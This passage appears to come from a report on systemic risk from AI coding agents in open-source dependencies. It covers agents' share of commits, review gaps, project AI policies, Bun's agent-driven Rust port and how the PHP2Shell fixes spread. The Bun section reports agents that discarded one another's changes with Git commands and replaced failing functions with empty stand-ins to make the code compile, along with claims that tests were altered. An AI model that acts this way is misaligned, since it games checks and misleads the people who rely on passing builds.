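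Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer.

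### How many projects depend on the same agent

Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) draws on the Coding Agents Index, which counts work on public GitHub that carries a recognisable mark from an agent. By late August 2026, the index had counted 136.1 million units of such work. Claude Code accounted for 77%, and the top three agents together for 91%.

The 77% is a poor estimate of market share because the index excludes private repositories and work that agents leave unsigned. It also counts commits, or saved changes, for Claude Code but pull requests for Codex. One Claude Code pull request contains about 25 commits on average. Among pull requests that agents opened themselves, Codex had 5.1 million in total and Claude Code had 4.2 million. In the latest full week, however, Claude Code had about three times as many marked pull requests as Codex.

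An agent's share also differs from its model's share, because customers of one agent may use several versions of a model, and agents from different vendors may run the same one. The index covers everything from hobby projects to core dependencies, so the mix in infrastructure software may be different. It still seems safe to conclude that a few companies' models write most of the public agent-written code.

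### A shock that reaches every agent

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve System examine what happens when a large number of agents share one foundation model, the model from which a vendor builds its agents. They borrow their approach from banking, where a bank can spread the risk of individual loans going bad by making many loans, but can't protect itself from a recession this way.

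In this mathematical model, each agent's harm in a given period has two parts. One is specific to that agent and averages μ. The other comes from a shock, such as a bad update to the AI model, that reaches every agent at once. The shock occurs with probability s and adds harm M.

As the fleet grows, the individual parts average out to μ, but the shock does not average out. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk as the average harm per agent in the worst periods. If w is the fraction of periods that count as the worst, then for a very large fleet this approaches

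Ms/w + μ

In the paper's worked example, a shock occurs in 3% of periods (s) and adds harm of 1 (M), while harm from other causes averages 0.15 (μ). The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of periods (w), so it raises average harm in those periods by 0.6, to 0.75. Average harm over all periods is only 0.18. Without the shock, harm in the worst periods would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

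The result assumes that the individual parts are independent of one another and of the shock, that s is no larger than w, and that agents' average exposure to the shock stays at 1 however large the fleet becomes. The numbers are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that an organisation may have seen only one fleet-wide event, or none, which makes s almost impossible to estimate. The theorem shows that adding agents doesn't dilute a shared shock, but it isn't evidence that large shocks are likely.

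A staged rollout reduces the exposure. If a vendor gives a bad update to 10% of agents and stops there, the shock adds 0.06 instead of 0.6, and the total falls from 0.75 to 0.21. But someone has to notice the fault during the first stage. They probably would if the update made agents crash, but might not if it made them slightly more likely to omit bounds checks.

Using several models may not remove all the shared risk. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that run on different models can still do harm together if they respond to one another more strongly under stress. They assume this stronger response and have not measured it in real agents.

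### What makes agents' mistakes differ

Agents that use the same model still work under different conditions, which should make their failures less correlated. The most important difference is probably the surrounding code, whose influence Sun and colleagues measured, so agents in different repositories will often make different errors.

Evidence is mixed on whether varying the prompt reduces the correlation between copies of one model. Begin and colleagues lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. Nogueira and colleagues found that varying the prompt made almost no difference on programming problems. Mixing models helped more, but achieved less than half of the gain that independence would have allowed.

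Partial independence can still reduce failures. When Ron and colleagues combined their missile programs into every possible group of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. About 68% of the groups never failed. Voting mostly removed errors found in only one program, and groups in which two programs shared the geometrical error still failed. Few software teams run three versions of a program, but independent tests and reviewers provide some of the same protection.

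A good test catches an error whichever model made it. But if the agent also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into them. An agent that believed every year has 365 days, for example, would probably write tests that assume the same. A human reviewer is less likely to share a model's blind spots, but many changes aren't reviewed by a second person. In a sample of 268 merged agent pull requests from more substantial public projects, Amplifying found that 45.5% had a human reviewer other than the author.

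People share blind spots too, since they learn from the same textbooks and use the same tools. The missile program comes from a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write it independently. Those programs also failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron and colleagues did not recruit new programmers for a side-by-side comparison, so it is unclear whether agents' errors overlap more than people's do.

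Even if the overlap is similar, agents' habits can change much faster. Programmers pick up a bad habit gradually and unevenly, while a vendor can give one to every customer's agent in a single update. The vendor can correct the habit just as quickly, but flawed code the agents have already written stays in use until someone finds and fixes it.

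## AI agents in the open-source packages that other software depends on

An error in a core dependency can reach a huge number of other products, whether an agent copied it from nearby code or introduced it independently. The risk depends on how much agents contribute to these packages and how well maintainers review their contributions. Public records give a rough idea of how much agents contribute but contain much less information about the quality of review.

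### How a change gets into a release

Anyone can propose a change to most open-source projects, and maintainers decide whether to accept it. Some maintainers work for companies that need the software, while others are volunteers who look after a package in their spare time.

Suppose a library for reading dates has two maintainers, only one of whom is still active. A contributor opens a pull request, the automated tests pass, and the active maintainer reads the change and merges it. Some weeks later, the maintainer publishes the current code as a new version on a registry such as npm, which makes the change available to users. If 50,000 projects use the library, one person has decided for all of them both to accept the change and to release it. Those projects can test the new version before adopting it, but their tests will mostly check whether their own software still works.

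Bigger projects divide this job. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most cloud servers, a contributor sends a change to the maintainers of the part it affects, and they forward the changes they accept. More people see each change this way, though a given part may still have only one or two maintainers.

Many core dependencies hardly change. The most-depended-on packages in sixteen registries come from 5,682 GitHub repositories that were still public in summer 2026. Of these, 2,149 had no commits other than merges in the year to 29 July. Agents can't add mistakes to a package that nobody is changing, but it may also lack a maintainer ready to fix existing ones.

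### Counting the commits that declare AI help

RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, estimates how much AI contributes to 15 widely used projects in *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* The estimate uses trailers, which are extra lines in a commit that name people or tools that helped with it. Claude Code, for example, can add a trailer naming Claude as a co-author. Of about 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026, fewer than 1% named an AI tool as co-author or an autonomous agent as author. Two projects accounted for 73% of those commits, and almost half of the projects had none.

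A scan of the 5,682 repositories behind the most-depended-on packages gives a higher figure of 4.13% for the same six months. It covers four signals:

1. a known AI agent as the commit's author or committer;
2. a known AI tool in a co-author trailer;
3. an "Assisted-by" trailer that names an AI tool or model;
4. a form of attribution specific to one tool.

RedMonk counted only the first two. To find out how much this mattered, the scan's author checked both groups of projects with each set of signals, leaving out merges.

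| Projects | Signals | Commits | Marked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 | RedMonk's two | 17,323 | 94 | 0.54% |
| RedMonk's 15 | All four | 17,323 | 182 | 1.05% |
| Most-depended-on | RedMonk's two | 308,354 | 11,002 | 3.57% |
| Most-depended-on | All four | 308,354 | 12,720 | 4.13% |

The extra signals add about half a percentage point in either group, while changing the group adds about three points. The choice of projects therefore explains roughly 85% of the gap. RedMonk picked projects by importance and number of contributors, and favoured ones written in C. The larger group contains many smaller, newer repositories, often run by companies.

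Neither group represents infrastructure as a whole. A low overall rate can also hide marked commits in an important project. Of the 94 marked commits in RedMonk's projects, 71 were in two projects, ESP-IDF (a toolkit for programming the chips in connected devices) and OpenSSL (a library that much software uses to encrypt network traffic).

### A fast rise in a small number of projects

The share of marked commits in the most-depended-on packages rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. It passed 5% in March and then stayed between 4.58% and 5.32%. Most of the jump came from Claude Code, whose co-author trailer appeared on 97 commits in December and 2,037 in March. Anthropic released two new models in February. Trailers from Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two other coding tools, each increased by fewer than 50 commits a month over the same period, so the jump probably wasn't caused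 by a general change in how developers disclose AI use.

Almost all of the year's rise was in commits by people who declared AI assistance, whose share grew from 0.08% to 4.92%. The share of commits authored by autonomous agents started at 0.40%, peaked at 1.33% and ended at 0.41%. More than half of the year's agent-authored commits came from Microsoft's repositories for its .NET packages.

This split doesn't reliably show how much of a change the AI wrote. A developer can have Claude Code write an entire change and then commit it under their own name with a co-author trailer, and the commit counts as assisted. The same trailer could mean that Claude fixed one line. The trailer also doesn't show whether the developer read the code before committing it.

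Agent use is very uneven across repositories. Of the 3,533 with any commits in the year, 687 had at least one marked commit. Ten repositories accounted for 40.8% of marked commits, and a hundred for 84.9%. But use is spreading, with 15.4% of active repositories having a marked commit in July 2026, up from 2.4% in August 2025.

Claude Code accounted for 57% of the tools named in these marks and Copilot for 28%, so a habit shared by all copies of either could affect many core packages at once. Codex accounted for only 1%. This is probably too low, because Codex often leaves its mark on the pull request and not on the commits, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Much?*

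These counts include only declared use. Robbes and colleagues point out that developers can switch the marks off, which makes the commits look entirely human. Instruction files are another sign of use. By July 2026, 353 of the 5,682 repositories (6.21%) had at least one, up from 0.07% in March 2025. In 125 of the 353, no commit declared any AI help during the year. Some of those teams may have written the file and then barely used an agent, but others probably used one without declaring it.

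### How core packages compare with other projects

Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents. Each project had at least ten stars (user bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. The researchers counted agent instruction and configuration files, as well as commits and pull requests marked as involving an agent. By 21 February 2026, 22.20% of the projects had at least one trace, and the researchers estimated that the true share could be as high as 28.66%.

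The upper estimate is meant to include hidden use. *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports a later run on the same projects, where the calculation is easiest to follow. By April, 18,768 of 127,670 projects had files for agents or had told Git to ignore such files. Only 64.66% of those had marked commits. Another 15,015 projects had marked commits but no files. If the same share of agent-using projects without files have marked commits, the 15,015 represent about 15,015 / 0.6466 ≈ 23,222 projects using agents. Adding the 18,768 with files gives 41,990 projects, or 32.89%, compared with 26.46% from visible traces alone.

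These percentages can't be compared directly with the 5.32% of commits in core packages, because a project counts as a user here after a single marked commit. On that basis, 21.3% of the projects in the April run had marked commits, compared with 19.4% of the active repositories behind core packages in the year to July. Maintainers of core packages therefore seem only a little behind other established projects in trying agents. The comparison is rough, since the April run covers an earlier period and also counts marks on pull requests.

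New projects use agents much more. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 72% to 76% of projects created after late August 2025 use them. Many of these projects are themselves tools for AI agents, so they may not represent future infrastructure well. Still, some of today's new packages will become core dependencies, and agents will have written much of their code from the start.

### The people left to check the code

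*Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) studied what happens to human contributors after a project adopts coding agents. The researchers used data from 11,097 repositories, covering January 2023 to May 2026. Because projects adopted agents at different times, the researchers could compare changes in adopting projects with changes in other projects over the same months.

The number of human contributors did not change significantly, but their density fell. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as people making up a smaller share of participation as agents' pull requests accumulate. Newcomers' share fell by 3.7 percentage points soon after adoption and stayed down. This isn't evidence that agents drive people away, because a share can fall without anyone leaving. But future maintainers are most likely to come from today's newcomers, so a lasting drop in newcomers' participation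 could leave each maintainer with more code to look after.

More encouragingly, the depth of review rose by 5.3%, so on average projects didn't respond to agents by reviewing less. But an average can hide changes that nobody else reads. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests received 63.7% less human review than people's. Among agents' pull requests that changed both an application and the files used to deploy it, between 43.1% and 56.2% merged with no outside review, typically in under 31 minutes. Those that did get a review waited between 15.6 and 49.8 hours, which gives busy teams an incentive to skip it.

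Reduced review would be less of a concern if agents made fewer mistakes than people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce defects, or less so, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is evidence that individual agent-written changes are not unusually dangerous. Core dependencies could still be at greater risk, because a similar error rate across many more changes means more errors, and agents' errors may be more alike than people's.

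### Three ways of handling AI contributions

Hora and Robbes (2026) note in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* that when code is easier to produce, projects get more of it to review. Some maintainers have stopped accepting outside code. According to the timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great*, the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing every outside pull request in January 2026. The same month, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports, after its maintainer had spent much of 2025 complaining about worthless AI-written ones.

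RedMonk's *Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026) compares the rules of about 70 organisations. RedMonk found that most policies put more weight on code quality and the burden on reviewers than on copyright, although copyright gets a lot of public attention.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* allows AI-written code but makes a person responsible for it. An agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the change. The person submitting the change must review all of the AI-generated code, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and include an "Assisted-by: LLM" tag. Extra rules apply to agents that look for bugs. For anything non-trivial, the agent should try to trigger the bug, write and test a fix, and state what it couldn't test. It must never send the result to maintainers itself.

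These rules depend largely on contributors' honesty. Sasha Levin, the developer who proposed writing them down, made no commitment to enforce them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, mentions at least one maintainer who removes the tags before accepting a change, so even a contributor who follows the rules may leave no public trace of AI use.

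Until July 2026, the tag was supposed to name the model and its version. Kernel developers dropped this because they saw it as free advertising for AI companies with little practical use. But it might have helped maintainers find a particular model's patches if that model turned out to regularly leave out some check. With only "LLM" in the tag, they would have to search all AI-assisted patches.

The Zig programming language project takes the opposite approach. Its code of conduct, described in *The new threshold for open-source contributions* (2026), bans AI-generated code and also forbids using language models to translate text, write documentation, brainstorm or look for vulnerabilities. The NetBSD operating system project is slightly less strict. It presumes AI-generated code is "tainted" and requires written approval before anyone commits it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros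 ban 'tainted' AI-generated code*.

A ban gives reviewers a simple reason to reject a suspicious change, but it can't stop a contributor who hides the use of AI. Extending the ban to vulnerability searches would also shut out useful reports. *OSS Is Going Just Great* records that Anthropic reported more than 500 serious flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in open-source libraries. Even curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, has praised one researcher's AI-assisted bug reports.

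Bun, which until recently was one of the best-known programs written in Zig, now relies on agents more than almost any other large project.

### Bun's port to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code. Its command-line tool has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it.

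Many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from mistakes in managing memory, such as releasing a block twice, using it after release or forgetting to release it. In Zig, the programmer has to avoid these mistakes everywhere in the code. Rust's compiler catches many of them before the program can run. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, thought that porting its 535,496 lines to Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year. The port took 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and cost about $165,000 at the model's public price.

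The work went as follows, as Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide for the other agents. An error in the guide could have spread to every file, so both reviewing agents and Sumner checked it.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial and then all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.
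3. One agent wrote each piece of code and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, with none of the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. A further agent made the corrections.
4. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then through failing tests, until Bun's whole test suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows.

Within two minutes of the start of the full translation, agents were disrupting one another's work with Git commands that set aside or discarded changes. Later, when Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. In both cases, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

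The reviewing agents were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots. They caught real errors, including one that would have made the program free the same memory twice. Sumner also read a lot of the code alongside the Zig original and checked that the reviewers were finding discrepancies. But the change added more than a million lines, and reading all of them during the port would have meant reading about 90,000 a day.

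The test suite was therefore probably the most important safeguard. On Linux it had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so the same ones could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. This made them much more independent than tests an agent writes for its own code. Bun reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but this does not rule out changes to them. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* relays critics' complaint that developers had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass.

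### What got past the tests

By 8 July, the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Bun did some necessary work inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that line in every build, but the Rust version runs only in developers' debugging builds, so the work stopped happening in the build that users receive.

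Another fault began with a temporary value of 64 that should have been 2,048. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. This exposed an old mistake in the Zig code, which could reach one position past the end of a list. The agents had copied the mistake into Rust. Copying was expected, since a port is supposed to preserve the original's behaviour, but it shows how a latent defect can survive a complete rewrite. Rust limited the damage by stopping with an error, whereas the Zig builds for macOS and Linux would have written outside the list.

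Rust's protection isn't complete either, because about 27,000 of the new version's 780,000 lines are in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks. Piirainen argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that this undermines the reason for the port. Sumner has, in effect, replied that most of these blocks are a single line, many are needed to call C and C++ libraries, and the number should fall.

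### From merge to release

Sumner merged the port on 14 May but didn't consider it ready for a stable release. The team then ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fed the program's parsers about 100 billion generated inputs, and people reviewed the resulting fixes. Users could install a test version. One of these users, the hosting company Prisma, had found that database connections in the old version never recovered after a program was paused and resumed. The Rust version fixed this.

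Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, nine weeks before Bun's own stable release. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy, and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. According to Sumner, start-up took about 10% less time on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. This is good evidence that the port worked, at least for one large program. The first stage of the rollout was also large for a million lines of new code.

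Meanwhile, the queue of unreviewed work grew. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. By mid-August, the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests and had missed several announced release dates. In the preceding month, the automated account had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790, according to Piirainen, who also quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Lockwood also argued that the $165,000 figure left out the cost of running tests and of all the work after the merge.

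Bun's team released the first stable Rust version, 1.4, on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The team says that since version 1.3 it has fixed more than 2,900 issues, reduced memory use and made Bun pass 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the program Bun is meant to replace. The next version, 1.4.1, fixed another 202 issues but gave some variables clashing names, so programs built with Elysia, a web framework, failed to load. The team corrected this in 1.4.2. Nothing published about the fault shows whether an agent or a person caused it.

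The port is a technical success so far, but it had advantages that most core dependencies lack. Bun had an exceptionally thorough test suite that worked for both languages, a lead developer who knew the old code well, and an owner that could pay for the computing and use the result in its own product first. A volunteer maintainer whose tests cover little of the code could use the same agents and get a much less reliable result.

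A count of declared AI use doesn't show how much human review each commit had. A co-author trailer naming Claude could belong to a small patch that a maintainer read line by line, or to one of thousands of commits that only other copies of Claude had read. Projects could make the trailers more useful by recording what a person had checked. Konstantin Ryabitsev, a kernel developer, has tried a version of the trailer that lists what the model did, such as design, code or tests, but it doesn't record who reviewed the result.

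Claude writes much of Bun's code, and Claude Code can't run without Bun. If a faulty version of Bun stopped Claude Code from starting, developers would lose the agent they normally use for repairs until they went back to an older version or fixed the problem another way.

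## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and how shared code reaches its users

A mistake in a released package affects other people only after they install that release, and it remains on their systems until they install a corrected one. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose server language is known. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP forced much of the web to update at once, which made the delay between a release and its installation unusually easy to measure. AI helped people find the flaws but had no part in writing them, so the case shows how flaws and fixes spread but provides little evidence of how often agents make mistakes.

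### Flaws that dated from 2012

A PHP process handles web requests one after another. If a request exceeds its memory limit, PHP abandons it and jumps to cleanup before starting the next. OVHcloud's *php2shell* traces both flaws to this jump. In one, PHP could stop while it was still preparing a request's data, then clean up the half-finished data as if it were complete. In the other, data left over from one visitor's request could remain during the next visitor's. An attacker who timed the interruption exactly, for example by submitting a file of a calculated size, could run commands on the server without a password. The pair became known as PHP2Shell, and PHP's security team rated each flaw 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

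Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* traces the earliest affected code to PHP 5.4.0, although the PHP project hasn't stated the full range of affected versions. PHP 5.4.0 came out in 2012, years before coding agents existed.

Outside experts audited PHP's core for two months in 2024, though a limited budget kept them to its most critical parts, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Clubic's *Ces failles critiques de PHP dormaient depuis des années* (2026) reports that a PHP developer had already noticed the root cause of the first flaw while fixing something the auditors had reported. The discussion stalled because nobody had shown that an attacker could use it and every proposed fix risked breaking other software. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the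 recent PHP security*, and it later described the delay as a structural failure.

On 11 August 2026, the security company Calif reported that an attacker could exploit the problem after all. Its researchers had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI independently identified the same weakness that day. Another security company, Wiz, found another way to exploit it later that month. Wiz estimates that AI let one researcher do in a week what would once have taken a team of specialists months. A person at Calif still decided where to look, according to a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

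### The leak and the rush to update

The PHP project gave Linux distributions the patches in advance and planned to publish them on 22 October, but word got out before then. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives most of the times below, in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers start circulating online |
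| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly records the first scan by a tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a security company with early access to the patches, publishes fixed software ahead of the agreed time |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |

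Chainguard's early release let anyone compare the fixed software with the old version and work out what had changed before most users had a fix to install.

Britain's cybersecurity agency urged organisations to consider disconnecting any system they couldn't fix immediately. The BBC took down some web portals. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia tools and services* (2026) describes how staff tried to keep the wikis running but took many supporting services offline. Some of those services couldn't return until volunteer developers made changes. The Straits Times' *Governments, companies take websites offline over PHP flaws* also lists the Port of Rotterdam, many Dutch hospitals and Japan's tax agency. Most of these shutdowns were precautions, and they affected public websites and online services. The list includes no shutdown of clinical equipment or port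 cranes.

### What attackers did

Early counts of attacks are hard to interpret. By midday on 22 October, Fastly had stored about 250,000 requests from tools with PHP2Shell in their names, but the senders had labelled about a third of that traffic as defensive. Lupa.cz's sponsored article *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* reports that PHP's security team found no working attack among the examples that circulated just after the release. Palo Alto Networks' research group withdrew an early claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government body, according to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026).

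Break-ins followed, some through equipment whose owners might not have known it contained PHP. The worst one described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part, But its Just the Start* began with Palo Alto Networks firewalls, which use PHP for their management pages. The attacker combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take full control of the firewalls. Inside one network affiliated with the US government, the attacker then decrypted a stored password and tried passwords on every user account. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on Check Point's security gateways from 30 October. Some of these attacks used destructive tools against the servers behind the gateways.

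About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat was exaggerated. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been an emergency or an overreaction. The low count doesn't settle that question. The attack was difficult to carry out on live systems, but many organisations had also updated or disconnected theirs, and nobody knows how many break-ins that prevented. Some thefts may also have left no trace. Wiz showed that an attacker could read passwords from a server's memory without running any code on it, and those passwords could still work after the fix was installed.

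### How a new version reaches its users

Consider again a date-reading library that 50,000 projects use. Its maintainer publishes version 2.4.0, which contains a new fault. Most of those projects specify a version range, such as "2.3.0 or later, but below 3.0.0", so a fresh installation uses 2.4.0 immediately. Many also have a lock file, which records the exact versions the team last installed. If it lists 2.3.1, every build keeps using 2.3.1 until someone changes the file.

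That someone is often an update bot, a program that checks for new releases and opens a pull request to adopt them. Some teams let the bot merge the change whenever their tests pass, while others wait a week or two in case other users report trouble. The fault could therefore reach one project within minutes but never reach another whose team updates after the maintainer has fixed it in 2.4.1.

Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu add another stage. A stable release mostly keeps the same package versions for years. When a flaw is found, the distribution's developers usually backport the fix, which means they add it to the old version without the other changes. Users get the fix with little risk of new faults. But the version number may stay the same, so it can be hard to tell from outside whether a server has the fix.

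Copied code is harder to track because an update bot may not recognise a library whose source was pasted into another project or whose finished copy was packed into an installer. Soon after PHP2Shell, a memory flaw in Brotli, a data compression library, became known. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) explains that PHP's Windows packages contained a copy of Brotli, which programs could reach through another component, cURL. PHP's own source code needed no change, but the team had to rebuild and republish the packages, and users then had to install them.

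Firmware, the software built into a device, often takes longest to update. Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) warns that phone systems, firewalls and monitoring tools may contain PHP even when this isn't obvious. Dmytro's *PHP2Shell* advises owners of routers and storage devices to wait for the manufacturer's update, because replacing one part of an integrated system by hand can break it.

### How long updates take

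How quickly websites received the PHP fix depended mostly on who had to install it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 live websites on supported versions of PHP that had not shown a fixed version the day after the release.

| Websites | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| On five networks where the host updates PHP | 95.6% | 96.4% |
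| On four cloud providers where each owner updates PHP | 12.5% | 22.7% |

Across all the sites, 49% reported a fixed version after two weeks. This figure is a minimum, because some servers received a backported fix that didn't change the version number. In mid-November, the scanning company Censys counted over 50 million exposed servers, more than half of them still unpatched, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

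Old versions were a bigger problem. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions the project no longer supported. IPinfo followed 265,141 sites on such versions, and only 2.8% moved to a fixed release within two weeks. Some hosts repaired old versions themselves. OVHcloud, which serves more than six million sites, wrote its own patches for the eight PHP versions that had no official fix.

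The older example of a slow repair is Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java library Log4j that became public in December 2021. Programs use Log4j to record events, and the flaw made it treat certain text as an instruction to fetch and run code from another computer. An attacker could type that text into a login box and wait for the program to record the failed login. Log4j had only a handful of volunteer maintainers, according to *Le manque de personnel et de financement explique la récente secousse*, but large companies had built it into their products. Products often included it indirectly, through several layers of other packages, so many users didn't know they had it. In 2022, the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

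Log4j was also in products from Siemens and other makers of industrial equipment. Owners of such equipment usually have to wait for the manufacturer's update, test it, and install it during a planned shutdown, because the equipment has to run the rest of the time. This can add months to a repair that takes a web host an afternoon.

Measurements for OT are scarcer. After attackers tampered with cooling systems in hundreds of French supermarkets on 11 and 12 October, IPinfo counted the refrigeration controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. The number in France fell from 1,324 before the attacks to 131 a month later, because owners disconnected the controllers from the internet instead of updating them. It had barely changed, to 125, about two weeks after researchers published six new flaws in November. These counts don't show how long owners took to install updates, since a reachable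 controller may already be updated. Disconnecting a controller keeps remote attackers out, but if its software also mishandled a date, it would still fail on that date.

### When slow updating helps

Slow updating delays a new fault's arrival as well as its repair. Which effect matters more depends on how soon someone finds the fault.

Suppose that each day a fixed share, r, of the users who don't yet have the newest version install it. If someone finds the fault after T days, the share of users who have it by then is 1 − (1 − r)^T. The maintainer releases a fix that day, and users install it at the same rate, so t days later the share still at risk is

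[1 − (1 − r)^T](1 − r)^t

The table compares users who update quickly (r = 50%) with users who update slowly (r = 2%).

| Users | Fault found after | Have the fault when it is found | Still have it 30 days after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 5 days | 97% | 0% |
| Slow | 5 days | 10% | 5% |
| Quick | 2 years | 100% | 0% |
| Slow | 2 years | 100% | 55% |

Waiting to update protects people well against a fault that others notice within days, but it only prolongs the danger from a latent defect like PHP2Shell, which nearly everyone already had. Real users also differ in how quickly they update. IPinfo's cloud sites made more than half of their two-week progress in updating during the first two days and then slowed down, which suggests that a few owners update promptly and many hardly ever do. Two-thirds of the cloud sites that hadn't changed were already at least four releases behind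 when the fix came out.

The XZ Utils case of 2024, a deliberate attack, is a real example of delay helping. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in almost every Linux distribution and was maintained by one exhausted volunteer. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, then hid a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On some distributions, it would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

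Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, and traced the delay to XZ. He published the finding on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release of XZ 5.6.0. By then, the backdoor had reached test and fast-moving editions of several distributions, including Debian, Fedora and openSUSE. Most stable editions avoided it only because they still used older versions of XZ. The backdoor might well have entered later stable editions if Freund had ignored the delay.

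### What an accidental fault would need

An agent's mistake could put as many systems at risk as PHP2Shell did only if it were in code that a great many systems run, not just install. PHP2Shell put nearly every PHP website at risk because every PHP request is subject to the memory limit. A related flaw that PHP announced two days later required an unusual combination of settings, and the team left the fix for the next regular release.

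The mistake would also have to pass the project's tests and then those of the distributions and companies that adopt the release. PHP2Shell survived 14 years of heavy use because it required a request to fail at a specific moment. Agents could plausibly leave similar faults, since the programs that Nogueira and colleagues studied shared errors most often in edge cases. A fault that made ordinary requests crash would probably not spread widely, because the first users to update would report it.

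Finally, the same trigger would have to affect many users before they installed a repair. PHP2Shell did nothing until an attacker sent a suitable request, and the attacker needed to know the exact version and build of PHP on each server, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. That slowed attacks. A flaw triggered by a date or a surge in traffic would not depend on such knowledge and could affect everyone in the same hour.

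Old software gives some protection, because a site that still runs PHP 7 can't receive a mistake that an agent adds to PHP 8.6. Emergency repairs remove much of this protection for everyone else, since they lead cautious operators to install new code within hours. These repairs are also becoming more common. IPinfo reports that more than 17,000 new software flaws were published in each of October and November 2026, about four times the monthly average for 2025. OVHcloud tested its PHP patches and had them reviewed twice, but it still warned customers that a script that exceeds its memory limit now stops without running its usual shutdown steps. That change was deliberate, but an accidental one that passed the same checks would have reached the same six million sites just as fast.

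## AI agents that change cloud infrastructure

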